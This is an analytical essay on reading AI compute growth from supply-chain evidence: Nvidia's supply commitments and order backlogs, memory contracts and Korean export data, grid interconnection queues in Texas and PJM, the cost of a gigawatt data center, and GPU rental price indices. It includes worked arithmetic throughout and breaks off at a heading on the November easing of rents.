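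Memory accounts for most of the $160 billion that Nvidia added to its supply commitments between April and July. The Yonhap reporter 정 (2026), in *엔비디아, 공급망 확보 약정 386조원…"주로 메모리 조달"* ("Nvidia's supply commitments reach 386 trillion won, mainly to procure memory"), attributes this to long-term contracts with Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron. Memory prices were rising steeply at the time, so part of the increase may reflect higher prices rather than larger orders.

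The payment schedule is more informative than the total. Of the $279 billion committed as of July, $92 billion fell due by January 2027, $87 billion in fiscal 2028, $88 billion in fiscal 2029 and only $12 billion after that. The $87 billion is less than half of what Nvidia would need to spend on goods in fiscal 2028 to meet the growth forecast, although Kress told analysts that the commitments gave her confidence in it. So as of July, the forecast also depended on inventory Nvidia would buy early and orders it had yet to place. The amounts for fiscal 2028 and 2029 are nearly identical, so they seem to reflect a fixed yearly quantity of memory more than a prediction about growth.

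(Shilov also gives a total of $540 billion, which includes commitments to customers as well as suppliers. It isn't a measure of how many chips are coming.)

### Memory contracts and Korean exports

Memory makers used to renegotiate prices for much of their output every quarter or so, which gave them little view of future demand. That had changed by the end of 2025. SK Hynix said in October that it already had customers for all of its 2026 production, including ordinary memory and flash. Samsung said it had buyers for the HBM it planned to make in 2026. In December, Micron said it had agreed price and volume for its entire 2026 HBM supply and could meet only half to two-thirds of what some important customers wanted.

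A supplier that is "sold out for 2026" has orders reaching about a year ahead. The contracts behind Nvidia's commitments extend that to about three years, at least for one very large buyer. But once SK Hynix has sold everything it can make, further demand can't raise its volume and can only show up in prices or in contracts for later years.

South Korea publishes some of the fastest price evidence. Its customs agency reports exports for the first ten and the first twenty days of each month, and its central bank publishes a monthly index of export prices. An analyst needs both to separate changes in quantity from changes in price. If the value of memory exports rises 150% while prices double, the quantity has risen by only a quarter (2.5 ÷ 2 = 1.25), and the rise in value mostly reflects scarcity. Korean HBM often goes to Taiwan for packaging, so a rise in shipments there can come a few months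 before a rise in finished accelerators.

Long-term contracts will make this indicator less sensitive. If more memory is sold at prices fixed a year or two earlier, average export prices will respond later to a change in demand. Spot prices, which apply to immediate sales, will still respond at once, but they cover only a small part of the market and can swing with traders' moods.

### Turning a backlog into a forecast

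The basic calculation divides orders by the rate of shipment:

quarters covered = backlog ÷ shipments per quarter

If a supplier has $300 billion of orders and ships $50 billion a quarter, its backlog covers six quarters. If a fifth of those orders are duplicates that buyers will later cancel, the real backlog is $240 billion and covers 4.8 quarters.

Growth in shipments shortens the cover further. If shipments start at $50 billion a quarter and rise by 10% each quarter, the supplier works through $300 billion of orders in just under five quarters, and through $240 billion in a little over four. If factory trouble instead cuts shipments to $40 billion a quarter, the supplier will report 7.5 quarters of cover on the same $300 billion. Because coverage can rise when a supplier is doing worse, it is hard to interpret without knowing what happened to shipments.

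A good forecast therefore starts with supply. An analyst estimates how much each stage can produce in each quarter, takes the smallest figure, and checks the backlog to confirm that buyers exist for that much output. Nvidia made its fiscal 2028 forecast this way. Kress said in August that customers' forecasts implied revenue would double, but that Nvidia expected growth of about 70% because supply was limited. Nvidia expected supply to remain a bottleneck until at least January 2028.

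Some contracts include a deployment schedule, which makes them a far better guide to when capacity will arrive than a total in dollars. Amazon's cloud division, for example, agreed to deploy 2 million more Nvidia GPUs between August 2026 and the middle of 2028, or about 250,000 a quarter if it spreads them evenly.

### Why backlogs overstate demand in a shortage

A cloud company that needs 100,000 accelerators and expects its supplier to fill only half of any order has a good reason to order 200,000. It may also order 100,000 each from two suppliers and plan to cancel whichever order comes later. If everyone does this, the shortage looks worse, which encourages buyers to pad their orders even more. Some buyers also pay in advance for a place in the queue before they know how much they will need.

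Nvidia's August figures show how little padding it would take to change the picture. Set fiscal 2027 sales at 100. Customers forecast that they would buy 200 the following year, and Nvidia could supply 170. The gap is 30, or 15% of what customers forecast. If 15% of those forecasts were padding, there would be no shortage at all. (That wouldn't make the 70% growth any less real, since Nvidia could still sell everything it made. It would mean that the unmet demand was an illusion.)

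Inventories add a second distortion, which economists call the bullwhip effect. Small changes in final demand turn into large changes in orders further up the supply chain. Suppose customers buy 100 units a quarter from a server maker, which keeps two quarters' worth of sales in stock. If sales rise to 110, the server maker wants 220 units in stock instead of 200, so it orders 110 to replace what it sold and 20 more to build up its stock, for a total of 130. Its chip supplier follows the same rule. After receiving orders for 130, it wants 260 units in stock instead of 200, so it orders 190 from the factory. A 10% rise in final demand has led to a 90% rise in factory orders.

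If final demand then stays at 110, the server maker doesn't need to add stock and orders 110. The chip supplier has 260 units but needs only 220, so it orders just 70. Factory orders have dropped by almost two-thirds, even though final customers never bought less.

Something close to this happened in the chip cycle of 2021 to 2023. During the pandemic, people bought more computers and phones, carmakers ran out of chips, and buyers ordered more than they needed. Susquehanna, a financial firm that tracked delivery times, found that the average wait for a chip had reached about 27 weeks by the spring of 2022, roughly double the normal time. Then consumer demand weakened and customers started using up their stocks. Micron's revenue fell from $30.8 billion in fiscal 2022 to $15.5 billion in fiscal 2023. Nvidia took a charge of about $1.3 billion in one quarter of 2022, largely for stock and purchases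 it no longer expected to need.

That collapse overlapped with the start of the AI boom. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, when memory makers were cutting production. Phones and PCs dominated memory orders that winter, so someone who used those orders to judge AI's prospects would have predicted a decline instead of growth.

AI is a far bigger part of the market in 2026, and the buyers are fewer, larger and better known. A company like Amazon can't easily hide two data centers' worth of surplus GPU orders from its supplier. Nvidia also checks for a finished site and secured funding, which should remove many purely speculative orders. I still expect some duplication across suppliers, which no single supplier can see. An AI lab might negotiate with two cloud companies for the same need, and both might order chips. Kress said hyperscalers also buy capacity from neoclouds to supplement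 their own construction, so one company's demand can reach Nvidia by two routes.

The bullwhip effect may be more serious than double ordering this time, because Nvidia is one of the buyers holding stock. Its inventory rose from $19.8 billion in October 2025 to $31.6 billion in July 2026. That increase is reasonable before a product launch, but if Nvidia turned out not to need 10% of its $390 billion of purchase commitments, it would have $39 billion of unwanted goods on order, roughly half of its operating profit in the latest quarter. Memory makers would see orders fall suddenly, possibly just as their new factories opened.

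### What makes an order firm

An order is stronger evidence when the buyer would lose more by walking away. A customer can revise a forecast it has shared with its supplier at no cost, and a purchase order it can cancel is only slightly better evidence. A buyer that has paid a nonrefundable 20% deposit will still take delivery as long as the chips are worth more than the remaining 80% of the price. Under a non-cancellable or "take-or-pay" contract, the buyer owes the money whether or not it wants the goods. Even then, a supplier may let a good customer delay, and a customer that goes bankrupt may never pay.

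By this test, the evidence from Nvidia's customers is mixed. The average time they took to pay rose from 45 days to 60 between April and July 2026. Nvidia attributes the change to longer payment terms on large orders that it will ship over several quarters. At July's rate of sales, 15 more days amounts to about $16 billion of extra credit. In a severe shortage, one might expect the seller to demand deposits instead. Perhaps Nvidia traded easier terms for longer commitments from customers with strong credit. If so, the orders could be quite firm, but the longer payment terms don't make them firmer.

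Further up the chain, sellers seem to have the stronger hand. As TrendForce reported in October, some component suppliers now want payment in advance.

Orders that the supplier helps to finance are weaker evidence of what the buyers believe, because the supplier would bear part of any loss. Kress said in August that AI labs relying on Nvidia's balance sheet would account for about a quarter of Nvidia's business in the following year. Nvidia's help includes investments and guarantees, and it has promised some neoclouds a minimum revenue on part of their capacity. These orders may well still lead to working data centers on schedule.

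### What a backlog can date

By December 2026 the number of accelerators that will arrive in 2027 is largely settled. New wafer and memory factories can't open in time, the added Kinsus capacity comes in late 2028, and Nvidia expects to sell all it can make. If the hyperscalers became convinced tomorrow that a takeoff was near, they could outbid other customers, pay more and sign contracts for 2028 and beyond. They couldn't do much to raise the world's total for 2027. A sudden change in belief would therefore show up first in prices and in long-dated commitments, and only much later in shipments. A jump in shipments next year will mostly reflect what buyers and suppliers decided in 2025 and 2026. (Epoch AI has argued that such delays will slow the growth of compute, a forecast that a later section takes up.)

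The order book predicts reasonably well when chips will arrive, but less well when they will be running, since a finished rack may wait for a building or for power. It is close to useless for predicting what that capacity will achieve. Like capex, a contract for GPUs doesn't show how buyers will divide them between research and customers, and it can't include software that nobody has written yet. Over the past year, the capacity to serve AI agents grew faster than compute, so even a perfect list of chip deliveries would have missed much of that growth.

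## What do power contracts and grid queues show?

Developers often request electricity years before they install servers, so these requests can reveal plans not yet visible in chip orders. But they are far less reliable than chip orders, because a request can cost almost nothing. In June 2026 the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs the grid for most of the state, was tracking requests for about 474 gigawatts (GW) from large customers. About 90% of that was for data centers (Vegas, 2026, *ERCOT Update*). The record for total demand on ERCOT's grid is about 91 GW.

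### How a data center gets power, and what each step costs

A developer first needs site control, the right to build on a piece of land. It then asks the local utility for a connection, and the utility and grid operator carry out a load study. The study simulates the network with the new customer attached and identifies which lines and substations need upgrading. The developer then signs an interconnection agreement, which sets the size of the connection and who pays for upgrades, and puts up financial security. It also has to arrange a supply of electricity, either through a power purchase agreement (a long-term contract with a power producer) or by generating it on site. Once the site is built, the grid operator approves energization, and power can flow.

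The table gives rough costs for a 1 GW site. The study fee and security are Texas figures, and the rest are estimates.

| Step | Typical commitment |
|---|---|
| Request for power | Almost nothing |
| Site control | A few million dollars for an option to buy, tens of millions to buy outright |
| Load study | $100,000 or more |
| Interconnection agreement | $50 million in security, plus a share of grid upgrades |
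| Power supply | About $6 billion over 15 years under a purchase agreement, or over $2 billion to build a gas plant |
| Construction and energization | About $12 billion |
| Servers and networking | About $33 billion |

The security deposit is about 0.1% of the cost of the site and its servers. Suppose a developer could sell a site with a guaranteed connection for a profit of $500 million, but would lose the whole $50 million deposit if the plan failed. The developer would break even with about a one-in-eleven chance of success. The deposit therefore deters people with no real plan, but not those whose plan has a small chance of working.

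A power purchase agreement is stronger evidence. In 2025 Amazon agreed to buy up to 1.9 GW from Talen Energy's nuclear plant in Pennsylvania through 2042, a contract that Talen valued at $18 billion. But a buyer that abandons a data center can often resell the electricity, so it risks much less than the contract's full value. The plant was also already running, so the deal secured power for Amazon without adding any to the grid.

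### How much of the Texas queue is real?

The interconnection queue is the list of projects waiting for permission to connect to the grid. Data Center Frontier's *ERCOT Puts Texas AI Megawatts to the Test* gives the breakdown from ERCOT's April 2026 report.

| Status in April 2026 | GW | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No studies submitted | 321.0 | 72% |
| Under ERCOT review | 93.7 | 21% |
| Study requirements met | 22.0 | 5% |
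| Approved to energize, not yet operating | 3.2 | 1% |
| Energized | 5.9 | 1% |
| **Total** | 445.8 | 100% |

The 5.9 GW includes cryptocurrency mines and factories as well as data centers. According to ERCOT's *Large Load Interconnection Status Update* (2026), ERCOT adds up the most power each site has ever drawn, even if the sites peaked at different times. An unofficial dataset, lli-radar's *ERCOT · Large-load interconnection · the public record*, puts operating load at 3.9 GW in March. Both sources count about 9 GW of total approvals, so much of the gap may come from how they measure operating load.

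Most of the requests are recent, and many are for connections years away, so the 1% doesn't show how many projects will eventually succeed. Measuring a completion rate would require following all the projects that applied in a given year and counting how many eventually opened. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory has done this for power plants and storage. Only 13% of the projects that joined US queues between 2000 and 2020 had been built, according to Nexithon Technologies' *The 2,061-Gigawatt Waiting Room* (2026). But solar farms and data centers fail for different reasons, so the 13% is better evidence that queues overstate what gets built than an estimate of how many AI data centers will open.

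For its 2025 demand forecast, ERCOT measured how much power connected data centers were actually using, which is closer to what an AI forecaster needs than how much they had requested. They were drawing only about half of what they had requested. ERCOT also assumed that new projects would start about six months late. At half the requested power, the 22 GW that had met study requirements in April would amount to about 11 GW of actual demand, even if every project opened.

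Signed contracts can also include projects that haven't met the grid operator's study requirements. American Electric Power (AEP) reported in the spring that its Texas utility had contracts for 41 GW of new load through 2030, 88% of it from data centers and crypto miners. But across Texas, projects that had at least met ERCOT's study requirements, including those already running, totaled only 31 GW. At least 10 GW of AEP's contracts were therefore for projects that still had to meet those requirements.

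### Why queues exaggerate demand

Joining the Texas queue used to require only an information form, according to ABC13 Houston's *As data centers seek to tap Texas’ energy*. A company that wants one 500 MW data center can ask four utilities for power and build wherever it gets the best offer. The queues then show 2 GW of demand, four times what the company needs. Other applicants have no AI customer and hope to sell the site to someone who does.

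James Burke, chief executive of the power producer Vistra, said in November that queues "were overstated across the country and especially in ERCOT," and blamed speculation by developers (Howland (2026), in *Midterms provide clarity on data center development*). His view carries some weight because power producers generally benefit when investors expect high demand.

The queue's growth is no more reliable than its size. Demand under study in Texas nearly tripled in 11 months, from just under 72 GW to over 200 GW, according to Henry's *Large Load Update*. By April 2026 the queue had passed 410 GW, after a batch of requests from a single utility, Oncor (RTO Insider, *ERCOT Large Load Interconnection Queue Hits 410 GW*, 2026). ERCOT had also proposed tougher rules to shrink the queue and a deadline for the first group of projects it would study. Such proposals give developers a reason to hurry,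 which can make the queue grow before it shrinks.

Actual demand has changed much more slowly. ERCOT's record peak rose from 85.5 GW in August 2023 to 91.1 GW in July 2026, an increase of less than 6 GW from all customers combined. (The peak slightly understates the growth of large customers, since some of them cut back when the grid is under strain.)

### What happens when regulators ask for proof

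Texas Senate Bill 6, passed in 2025, requires large customers to pay study fees, prove site control and disclose similar requests they have made elsewhere. In June 2026 the state approved a new process for customers of 75 MW or more. ERCOT had been studying projects one at a time, but each new project could invalidate the studies of others, so it now studies them together, starting with a group called Batch Zero (ERCOT, 2026). "Base loads" keep the capacity that earlier studies gave them. "Studied loads" may get all, some or none of what they asked for. All other loads must wait for a later batch.

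Vegas's preliminary count from late July covers 498 GW of requests. Projects totaling 274 GW had no qualifying study, and another 20 GW dropped out because the developers didn't submit a model of how their equipment would behave on the grid. About 205 GW remained eligible, including 65 GW of likely base load.

The drop is steeper at Oncor, which had 293 GW of data center requests at the end of September but had submitted only 45 GW of projects of all kinds to Batch Zero. ERCOT provisionally classed 24 GW of that as base load and 21 GW as studied load. Nexithon Technologies reports that 10 GW of the base load was already energized. That is more than ERCOT had observed in the whole state in April, so it probably refers to the approved size of the connections, not the power they draw.

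An eligible project may not be ready to build. In June the consultancy Enverus screened 197 projects for signs of readiness and expected only 55 of them, totaling 21.7 GW, to enter Batch Zero. That is about a tenth of the capacity ERCOT later found eligible. Many applications also appear to have been immature. ERCOT said that only about 18% of the first 290 models it reviewed were acceptable as submitted.

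Data center requests to AEP's Ohio utility fell from over 30 GW to about 13 GW after reserving capacity became more expensive. In July 2025, regulators approved a tariff that makes large new data centers pay for at least 85% of the capacity they reserve, for up to 12 years, even if they use less. Nothing suggests that demand for AI halved that summer, so many of the withdrawn requests were probably speculative, though some of the developers who left may have had real projects they could build elsewhere.

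A similar cut is likely in Texas in 2027. ERCOT plans to tell Batch Zero projects in the spring how much power they can have, then require proof of site control and more financial security around June. If the queue shrinks then, the new deadline will be a more likely cause than a change in companies' expectations for AI.

### What one gigawatt buys

Converting power into chips and money helps to show which of these totals are plausible. The following estimate is for a 1 GW site full of Nvidia's GB200 systems, which companies were installing in large numbers in 2025. It assumes that:

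- cooling and other overheads add 20% to the power the computers use;
- each accelerator, with its share of processors, networking and storage, draws 2 kilowatts (kW);
- each accelerator and its share of that equipment costs $80,000;
- the building, cooling and electrical equipment cost $12 billion;
- each accelerator can do 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at 16-bit precision, a standard number format for training;
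- the site achieves 30% of that maximum on average over a year, including idle time.

accelerators = 1,000,000 kW ÷ 1.2 ÷ 2 kW ≈ 417,000

cost = 417,000 × $80,000 + $12 billion ≈ $45 billion

yearly compute = 417,000 × 2.5 × 10¹⁵ × 31.5 million seconds × 0.3 ≈ 10²⁸ operations

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4, which it released in 2023. The site could perform that many operations in less than a day.

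The Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, which Oracle runs for OpenAI, provides a check on the estimate. Its developers planned for 1.2 GW, which implies 500,000 accelerators. In May 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Oracle would buy about 400,000 for the site, for around $40 billion. Spare electrical capacity and higher overheads probably explain most of the difference. At Oracle's price of $100,000 per accelerator, the cost of the 1 GW site would rise to about $54 billion, which is within the $50 billion to $60 billion that Nvidia's Jensen Huang has quoted.

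At $45 billion per gigawatt, the data centers in the Texas queue would cost about $19 trillion. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta would need 26 years to spend that much at their 2026 rate of capex, even if they spent all of it in Texas. The 205 GW eligible for Batch Zero would cost about $9 trillion, so most of it can't be built this decade either. The 21.7 GW that Enverus picked out would cost about $1 trillion, which is a large sum but possible to spend over several years.

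Gigawatts are a poor measure of growth in compute because AI chips are becoming more energy-efficient. Epoch AI has found that leading AI chips do about 40% more work per unit of energy each year. At that rate, a gigawatt of new chips does roughly twice as much work as a gigawatt of chips from two years earlier, so a forecast that assumed compute grows only as fast as power would be too low.

Satellite images avoid many of the problems with queues because they show actual construction, while a company can file the same project in several queues. Epoch AI runs a tracker of large AI sites that estimates their power partly from the cooling equipment visible from above. Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so the amount of cooling indicates roughly how much power the site can handle. Epoch AI checks these estimates against permits and company announcements. At its launch in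 November 2025, the tracker covered only about 15% of the AI compute that chipmakers had delivered, and images can't show how many racks are running or what they are used for. For the largest sites, though, the tracker is much better evidence of construction than a queue.

### PJM's forecasts and auction prices

PJM runs the grid for Washington, D.C., and all or part of 13 states from New Jersey to Illinois. Its territory includes northern Virginia, which has the world's largest concentration of data centers. Unlike ERCOT, PJM doesn't keep one central queue for large customers. Local utilities handle the requests and report the growth they expect, which PJM uses in its forecasts. In January 2025 it forecast that peak demand would grow by 32 GW between 2024 and 2030, and that data centers would account for 30 GW of that growth.

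Some utilities' figures separate early plans from firm contracts. In September 2025, Dominion Energy, the main utility in northern Virginia, had about 47 GW of data center capacity at some stage of contracting. About a fifth of that had reached the final stage, an electric service agreement, in which the customer commits to paying for service. Customers for the rest had authorized Dominion to begin engineering or construction work and would have to reimburse its costs if they withdrew.

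PJM also holds auctions that pay power plants to be available in a future year. The price was $28.92 per megawatt per day for the year starting in June 2024. For the year starting in June 2027, an auction held in December 2025 set the price at $333.44, the maximum the rules allowed, and PJM still came 6.6 GW short of the capacity it wanted. Once the price reaches its cap, it can't rise with demand, so the shortfall becomes the more useful number.

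These prices are partly a product of the same forecasts, so they don't independently confirm an AI boom. PJM decides how much capacity to buy from its demand forecast, which includes data centers that don't exist yet. If utilities overstate growth, the auction price will be too high. The prices are also too low to deter AI companies. At $333.44 per MW-day, capacity for a 1 GW site costs about $122 million a year, or 0.3% of the cost of building and equipping it.

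### National demand and the wait for equipment

In November 2025 the consultancy Grid Strategies added up forecasts from utilities across the United States. The total was a 166 GW rise in peak demand by 2030, with about 90 GW of that from data centers. Grid Strategies considered data center growth of about 65 GW more realistic, based on market analysts' expectations. At $45 billion per gigawatt, 65 GW over five years would cost nearly $600 billion a year. The hyperscalers' budgets are now large enough to make that plausible, although they also cover other countries and other kinds of computing.

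Equipment shortages could keep the total lower. At the end of 2025 GE Vernova, one of the three main makers of large gas turbines, had orders and reservations for 83 GW, or about four years of production at its target of about 20 GW a year. Utilities and foreign buyers account for much of that, so turbine orders alone are a poor measure of AI demand. The research firm Wood Mackenzie put the average wait for a large power transformer at 128 weeks in the second quarter of 2025. Both waits are much longer than the eight to ten months it takes to make and install an accelerator.

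Some companies avoid the wait for a grid connection by generating their own power. Enverus identified 23 Texas projects, totaling about 12 GW, that had bypassed the queue this way. Such projects can burn gas in smaller turbines or engines, which are often quicker to get. ERCOT is also offering earlier connections to customers who let it reduce their power use when local lines are overloaded. Queues overstate total demand, but they can miss some of the most urgent projects, which may be the most relevant to a takeoff.

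### Local opposition and the Texas pause

On August 3, 2026, Governor Greg Abbott of Texas ordered an audit of data centers seeking grid connections, and ERCOT stopped approving new ones of 75 MW or more. The audit involves 250 to 300 projects, most of them data centers, according to ABC13 Houston's *Texas will audit up to 300 projects, mostly data centers* (2026). Officials are checking whether the projects qualify for Batch Zero and separately collecting information on their effects on nearby communities. ERCOT's report is due on December 10.

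The pause affects real projects. ERCOT listed 17 large data centers and crypto sites that had finished every other step and expected approval by the end of 2026. Together they plan to draw up to 6.6 GW within five years, more than all the large customers that ERCOT had observed running in April. The research firm BloombergNEF warned that the audit could delay 49.8 GW of data center load and cost projects up to $15 billion (Patel (2026), in *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load*). Sites between 25 and 75 MW can still connect, which gives developers a reason to build just below the limit. In April, 157 data center and crypto projects were already in that range, averaging 56 MW.

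Opposition has spread well beyond Texas. In September 2026 the board of Loudoun County, at the center of northern Virginia's data center cluster, voted to pause new applications, as DCD's *Abbott halts new Texas data center permits pending ERCOT audit* notes. Residents commonly object to noise, water use and higher electricity bills. Data Center Watch, a project that tracks these disputes, found that local opposition had blocked or delayed $98 billion of US projects in the second quarter of 2025. That total includes both canceled projects and ones that may open a few months late, so the lasting effect is probably much smaller.

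Arend Kapteyn, chief economist at the bank UBS, expects that opposition will delay some spending in the near term but won't slow data center growth over two to three years, because developers can move to other states and countries (中金在线's *瑞银：AI基建撑起全球增长半边天 云厂商明年资本开支达1.75万亿美元* (2026)). That seems likely as long as only a few places refuse data centers. If many states adopted pauses like the one in Texas, developers would have fewer places to go, and turbine and transformer shortages would slow their moves.

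A drop in new connections could therefore come from weaker demand for AI or from obstacles to building, and the price of renting accelerators should help distinguish the two. If demand is weakening, data centers already running should have spare capacity, and their operators should cut prices. If permits or power are the obstacle, customers will compete for the accelerators already in service, and rental prices should rise even as construction slows.

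## What does the price of renting a GPU measure?

Companies that don't own GPUs can rent them by the GPU-hour, which is one chip for one hour. At the end of November 2026, an hour on Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, cost about $2.95, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). The H200 cost $6.88, and the newer B200 and B300 cost $9.52 and $10.85.

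GPU rental prices can change within days, while capital spending takes months or years to respond to demand. But a GPU-hour isn't a standard unit of computing. The H200 has the same processor as the H100 and about 75% more memory, yet customers paid more than twice as much for it. Large models need a lot of memory to run, which probably explains most of the difference.

The trend in rental prices therefore depends on the chip. H100 rental prices peaked at $2.94 in May, according to Leodex's *H100 GPU rental rates retreat after May spike, Bloomberg Terminal index shows* (2026), and were almost exactly the same six months later. Renting an H200 cost between $3.47 and $3.78 in mid-June, according to FutureSearch's *January 2027* (2026), and the price had nearly doubled by late November.

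### Which prices go into an index

Most rentals are private deals, so each index provider has to decide which prices to collect. Ornn uses only completed transactions (Chowdhry, 2026, *Intercontinental Exchange and Ornn Launching Suite Of GPU Compute Futures Contracts*). Silicon Data (2025) launched its daily H100 index with 3.5 million price points from rental platforms, which it adjusts for differences in how providers set up the chips. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) describes a monthly survey of more than 100 buyers and sellers. SemiAnalysis also publishes an hourly composite that combines this survey with prices from clouds and marketplaces and gives hyperscalers extra weight (*GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*).

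| Index | Main inputs | Type of rental |
|---|---|---|
| Ornn | Completed transactions | Spot (immediate use) |
| Silicon Data | Prices from many kinds of provider, standardized | Hourly rental |
| SemiAnalysis, one-year | Survey, checked against actual deals | One-year contracts |
| SemiAnalysis, composite | Market prices plus the survey | A mixture |

In mid-October 2026, an H100 rented for $2.74 an hour by one measure and $3.53 by another, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The lower figure comes from completed rentals at neoclouds and gives more weight to larger rentals. The higher figure is the median of 36 rates advertised by 34 providers, so an expensive provider with few customers counts as much as a cheap one with thousands.

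Weighting prices by the number of GPUs rented could alone produce a gap of that size. Suppose three providers charge $2.50, $3.50 and $4.50, and customers rent 800 GPUs from the first, 150 from the second and 50 from the third. The median listing is $3.50, but the average price per rented GPU is $2.75. Customers also negotiate discounts that never appear in a listing.

The price also depends on the terms of the rental. AIMultiple (2026) found that in November, spot capacity, which the provider can take back at short notice, cost about 46% less than on-demand rental of the same recent chip from the same provider. An index could therefore fall just because more of its data came from cheaper kinds of rental, so careful index providers try to correct for changes in the mix.

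### What it costs to own a GPU for an hour

An owner has to earn back the cost of the money tied up in a chip and the value the chip loses as it ages:

yearly rent ≈ chip price × (cost of finance + expected loss of value) + running costs

Dividing a GPU's annual cost by the hours it is rented each year gives the break-even price per hour. Take a GPU that costs $35,000, including its share of the server. The owner pays 10% a year in financing, the chip loses 25% of its value a year, and customers rent it for 80% of the 8,760 hours in a year.

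$35,000 × (0.10 + 0.25) ÷ (8,760 × 0.80) ≈ $1.75 an hour

Electricity, space and staff might add another 50 cents. If the cost of finance rises to 15% and nothing else changes, the $1.75 becomes about $2.00, so the break-even price goes up by 25 cents without any increase in demand for computing.

The $35,000 figure is realistic for an H100. Hashrate Index's *Announcement* lists median asking prices of $30,750 for a refurbished H100 and $40,555 for a new one, each including its share of an eight-GPU server. It lists a B300 at $68,035, for which the same assumptions give a break-even rent of about $3.40 an hour before running costs. At the late-November price of $10.85 an hour, an owner who rented out a B300 for 80% of the year would collect about $76,000, more than the purchase price.

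But owners can't count on that price lasting. In July, *Nvidia GPU Debt Backstop Unleashes the AI Project Trinity* (Nishball, Cheang and Fong, 2026) put six-year contracts for the GB300 at about $4.00 an hour and modeled a one-year rental at $6.75. The GB300 is a version of the B300 built into full racks. The six-year price is close to what the formula gives once running costs are added. Long contracts seem to follow the cost of ownership, while short ones seem to include a large premium for scarcity.

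The two prices also give a rough idea of how buyers and sellers in July expected rents to change. If rent averages $4.00 over six years and is $6.75 in the first, it must average about $3.45 in the other five. Some of that discount compensates customers for committing early. Even so, they seem to have expected rents on this chip to fall by almost half, because of newer chips, an easing shortage or both.

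### The fall to 2025 and the rise in 2026

The two indices from SemiAnalysis give quite different histories for the H100.

| H100 rent per hour | Composite index | One-year contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2023 | $6.62 | $2.65–3.30 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | $3.91 | $1.90–2.10 |
| October 2025 | $2.84 | $1.45–1.95 |
| March 2026 | $2.80 | $2.00–2.70 |

Rents fell between 2023 and 2025 because providers had plenty of H100s and competed for customers. The composite dropped 57%, but the midpoint of the range for one-year contracts dropped only 43%. One-year contract prices then rose 38% in five months, from $1.70 to $2.35, while the composite fell four cents.

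The composite missed the rise because many providers keep their on-demand price fixed for months. When demand increases, they sell out first and raise the price later, if at all, whereas prices in spot transactions react within days. On-demand H100s had sold out by February 2026. SemiAnalysis therefore recommends watching the share of on-demand GPUs in use rather than their price.

Rental prices for Blackwell chips rose much faster. On Ornn's index, the price of a B200 rose from $2.31 in early March to $4.95 six weeks later, according to the investor Tunguz, and by late November it was more than four times its March level.

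Rents for older chips unexpectedly rose too. In 2025, many people in the industry expected Blackwell, which does the same work more cheaply, to push H100 rents down. Some financial analysts criticized cloud companies for assuming that a GPU stays useful for six years. But by spring 2026, customers were renewing H100 contracts at the price they had agreed to two or three years earlier.

The break-even rent falls if owners expect their chips to lose less value. In the H100 example, lowering the expected loss from 25% a year to 10% would reduce the break-even rent from $1.75 to $1.00. Rents rose anyway, so owners of old chips earned a windfall in 2026. The cost formula can't explain that windfall because it gives only the break-even rent, and customers bid well above that in a shortage.

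### What pushed rents up

Growing demand for inference, especially for AI agents, best explains the rise in price. The supply of compute was growing quickly, which would normally lower the price, so demand must have grown even faster. Agents use far more compute than chatbots because they work through many steps and often run in parallel. The next section covers whether their use is growing as fast as the hardware.

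Tunguz links the jumps in B200 prices to particular models. He says every major release since September 2025 came before or during a jump. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because AI companies release major models so often that almost any jump would fall close to one. A better test would be to count the releases that had no jump after them.

Late deliveries made the shortage worse. In the spring, SemiAnalysis reported that customers had already booked all the capacity due to open before August or September. In August, SpaceX was offering large amounts of compute within three to five months, and SemiAnalysis expected it to charge $30 million to $50 million a year per megawatt, a price that was partly for getting the chips early. At 2.4 kilowatts for each GPU and its supporting equipment, the figure used in the previous section, that comes to roughly $8 to $14 per GPU-hour.

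Memory costs also contributed. As memory became more expensive, server makers raised prices by more than their own costs had risen, and some cloud companies delayed or abandoned new clusters. Customers who can't get new chips compete for old ones, which can raise the rent on those too. Higher server prices alone would explain the 65-cent rise in one-year H100 contracts only if the $35,000 in the formula had risen by about $13,000, or 37%. They might account for part of the H100's rise, but they can't explain why the B200's rent doubled in six weeks.

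Customers also held on to GPUs they might need later. Companies with on-demand machines wouldn't give them up, some sublet part of their clusters, and AI labs renewed old contracts instead of letting the chips return to the market. This hoarding resembles the double ordering that inflates chip backlogs, and could reverse quickly if customers stopped worrying about supply.

(SemiAnalysis has a commercial interest in this market. It sells rental data, advises lenders and arranges some rentals itself, which gives it access to real prices but also a reason to want the market to grow.)

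### How lenders affect rents

Cloud companies often borrow to buy GPUs, using the chips or the contracts to rent them out as security. Nishball and colleagues report that lenders typically advance 70% to 80% of the value. Lenders also want a GPU cluster to generate at least 1.3 times its loan payments in cash, so a cluster with payments of $100 million a year has to generate $130 million. If that cash fell by 23%, it would only just cover the payments.

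The interest rate on a neocloud's debt depends mostly on who has promised to pay the rent. CoreWeave borrowed at 5.9% for a project backed by Meta, while its unsecured five-year bonds yielded about 10%. Lenders also rely on Nvidia's guarantees to neoclouds. In one example, Nvidia promises an average of $2.36 an hour over six years, well below the market price, and lenders decide how much to lend as if the cluster would earn only that amount.

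When lenders advance less, owners have to put in more of their own money, and they expect a much higher return on it than a lender does. Suppose loans cost 6% and owners want 25%:

- with 80% borrowed, the average cost of finance is 9.8%;
- with 60% borrowed, it is 13.6%.

For the $35,000 GPU, the change adds about 19 cents an hour to the break-even rent. That is too little to explain the rise in 2026, and the timing is wrong as well. The clearest reports of lenders pulling back date from November, when several rents were already falling. Tighter lending could still raise rents later by keeping new clusters from opening. (A later section covers credit conditions more widely.)

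### The easing in November

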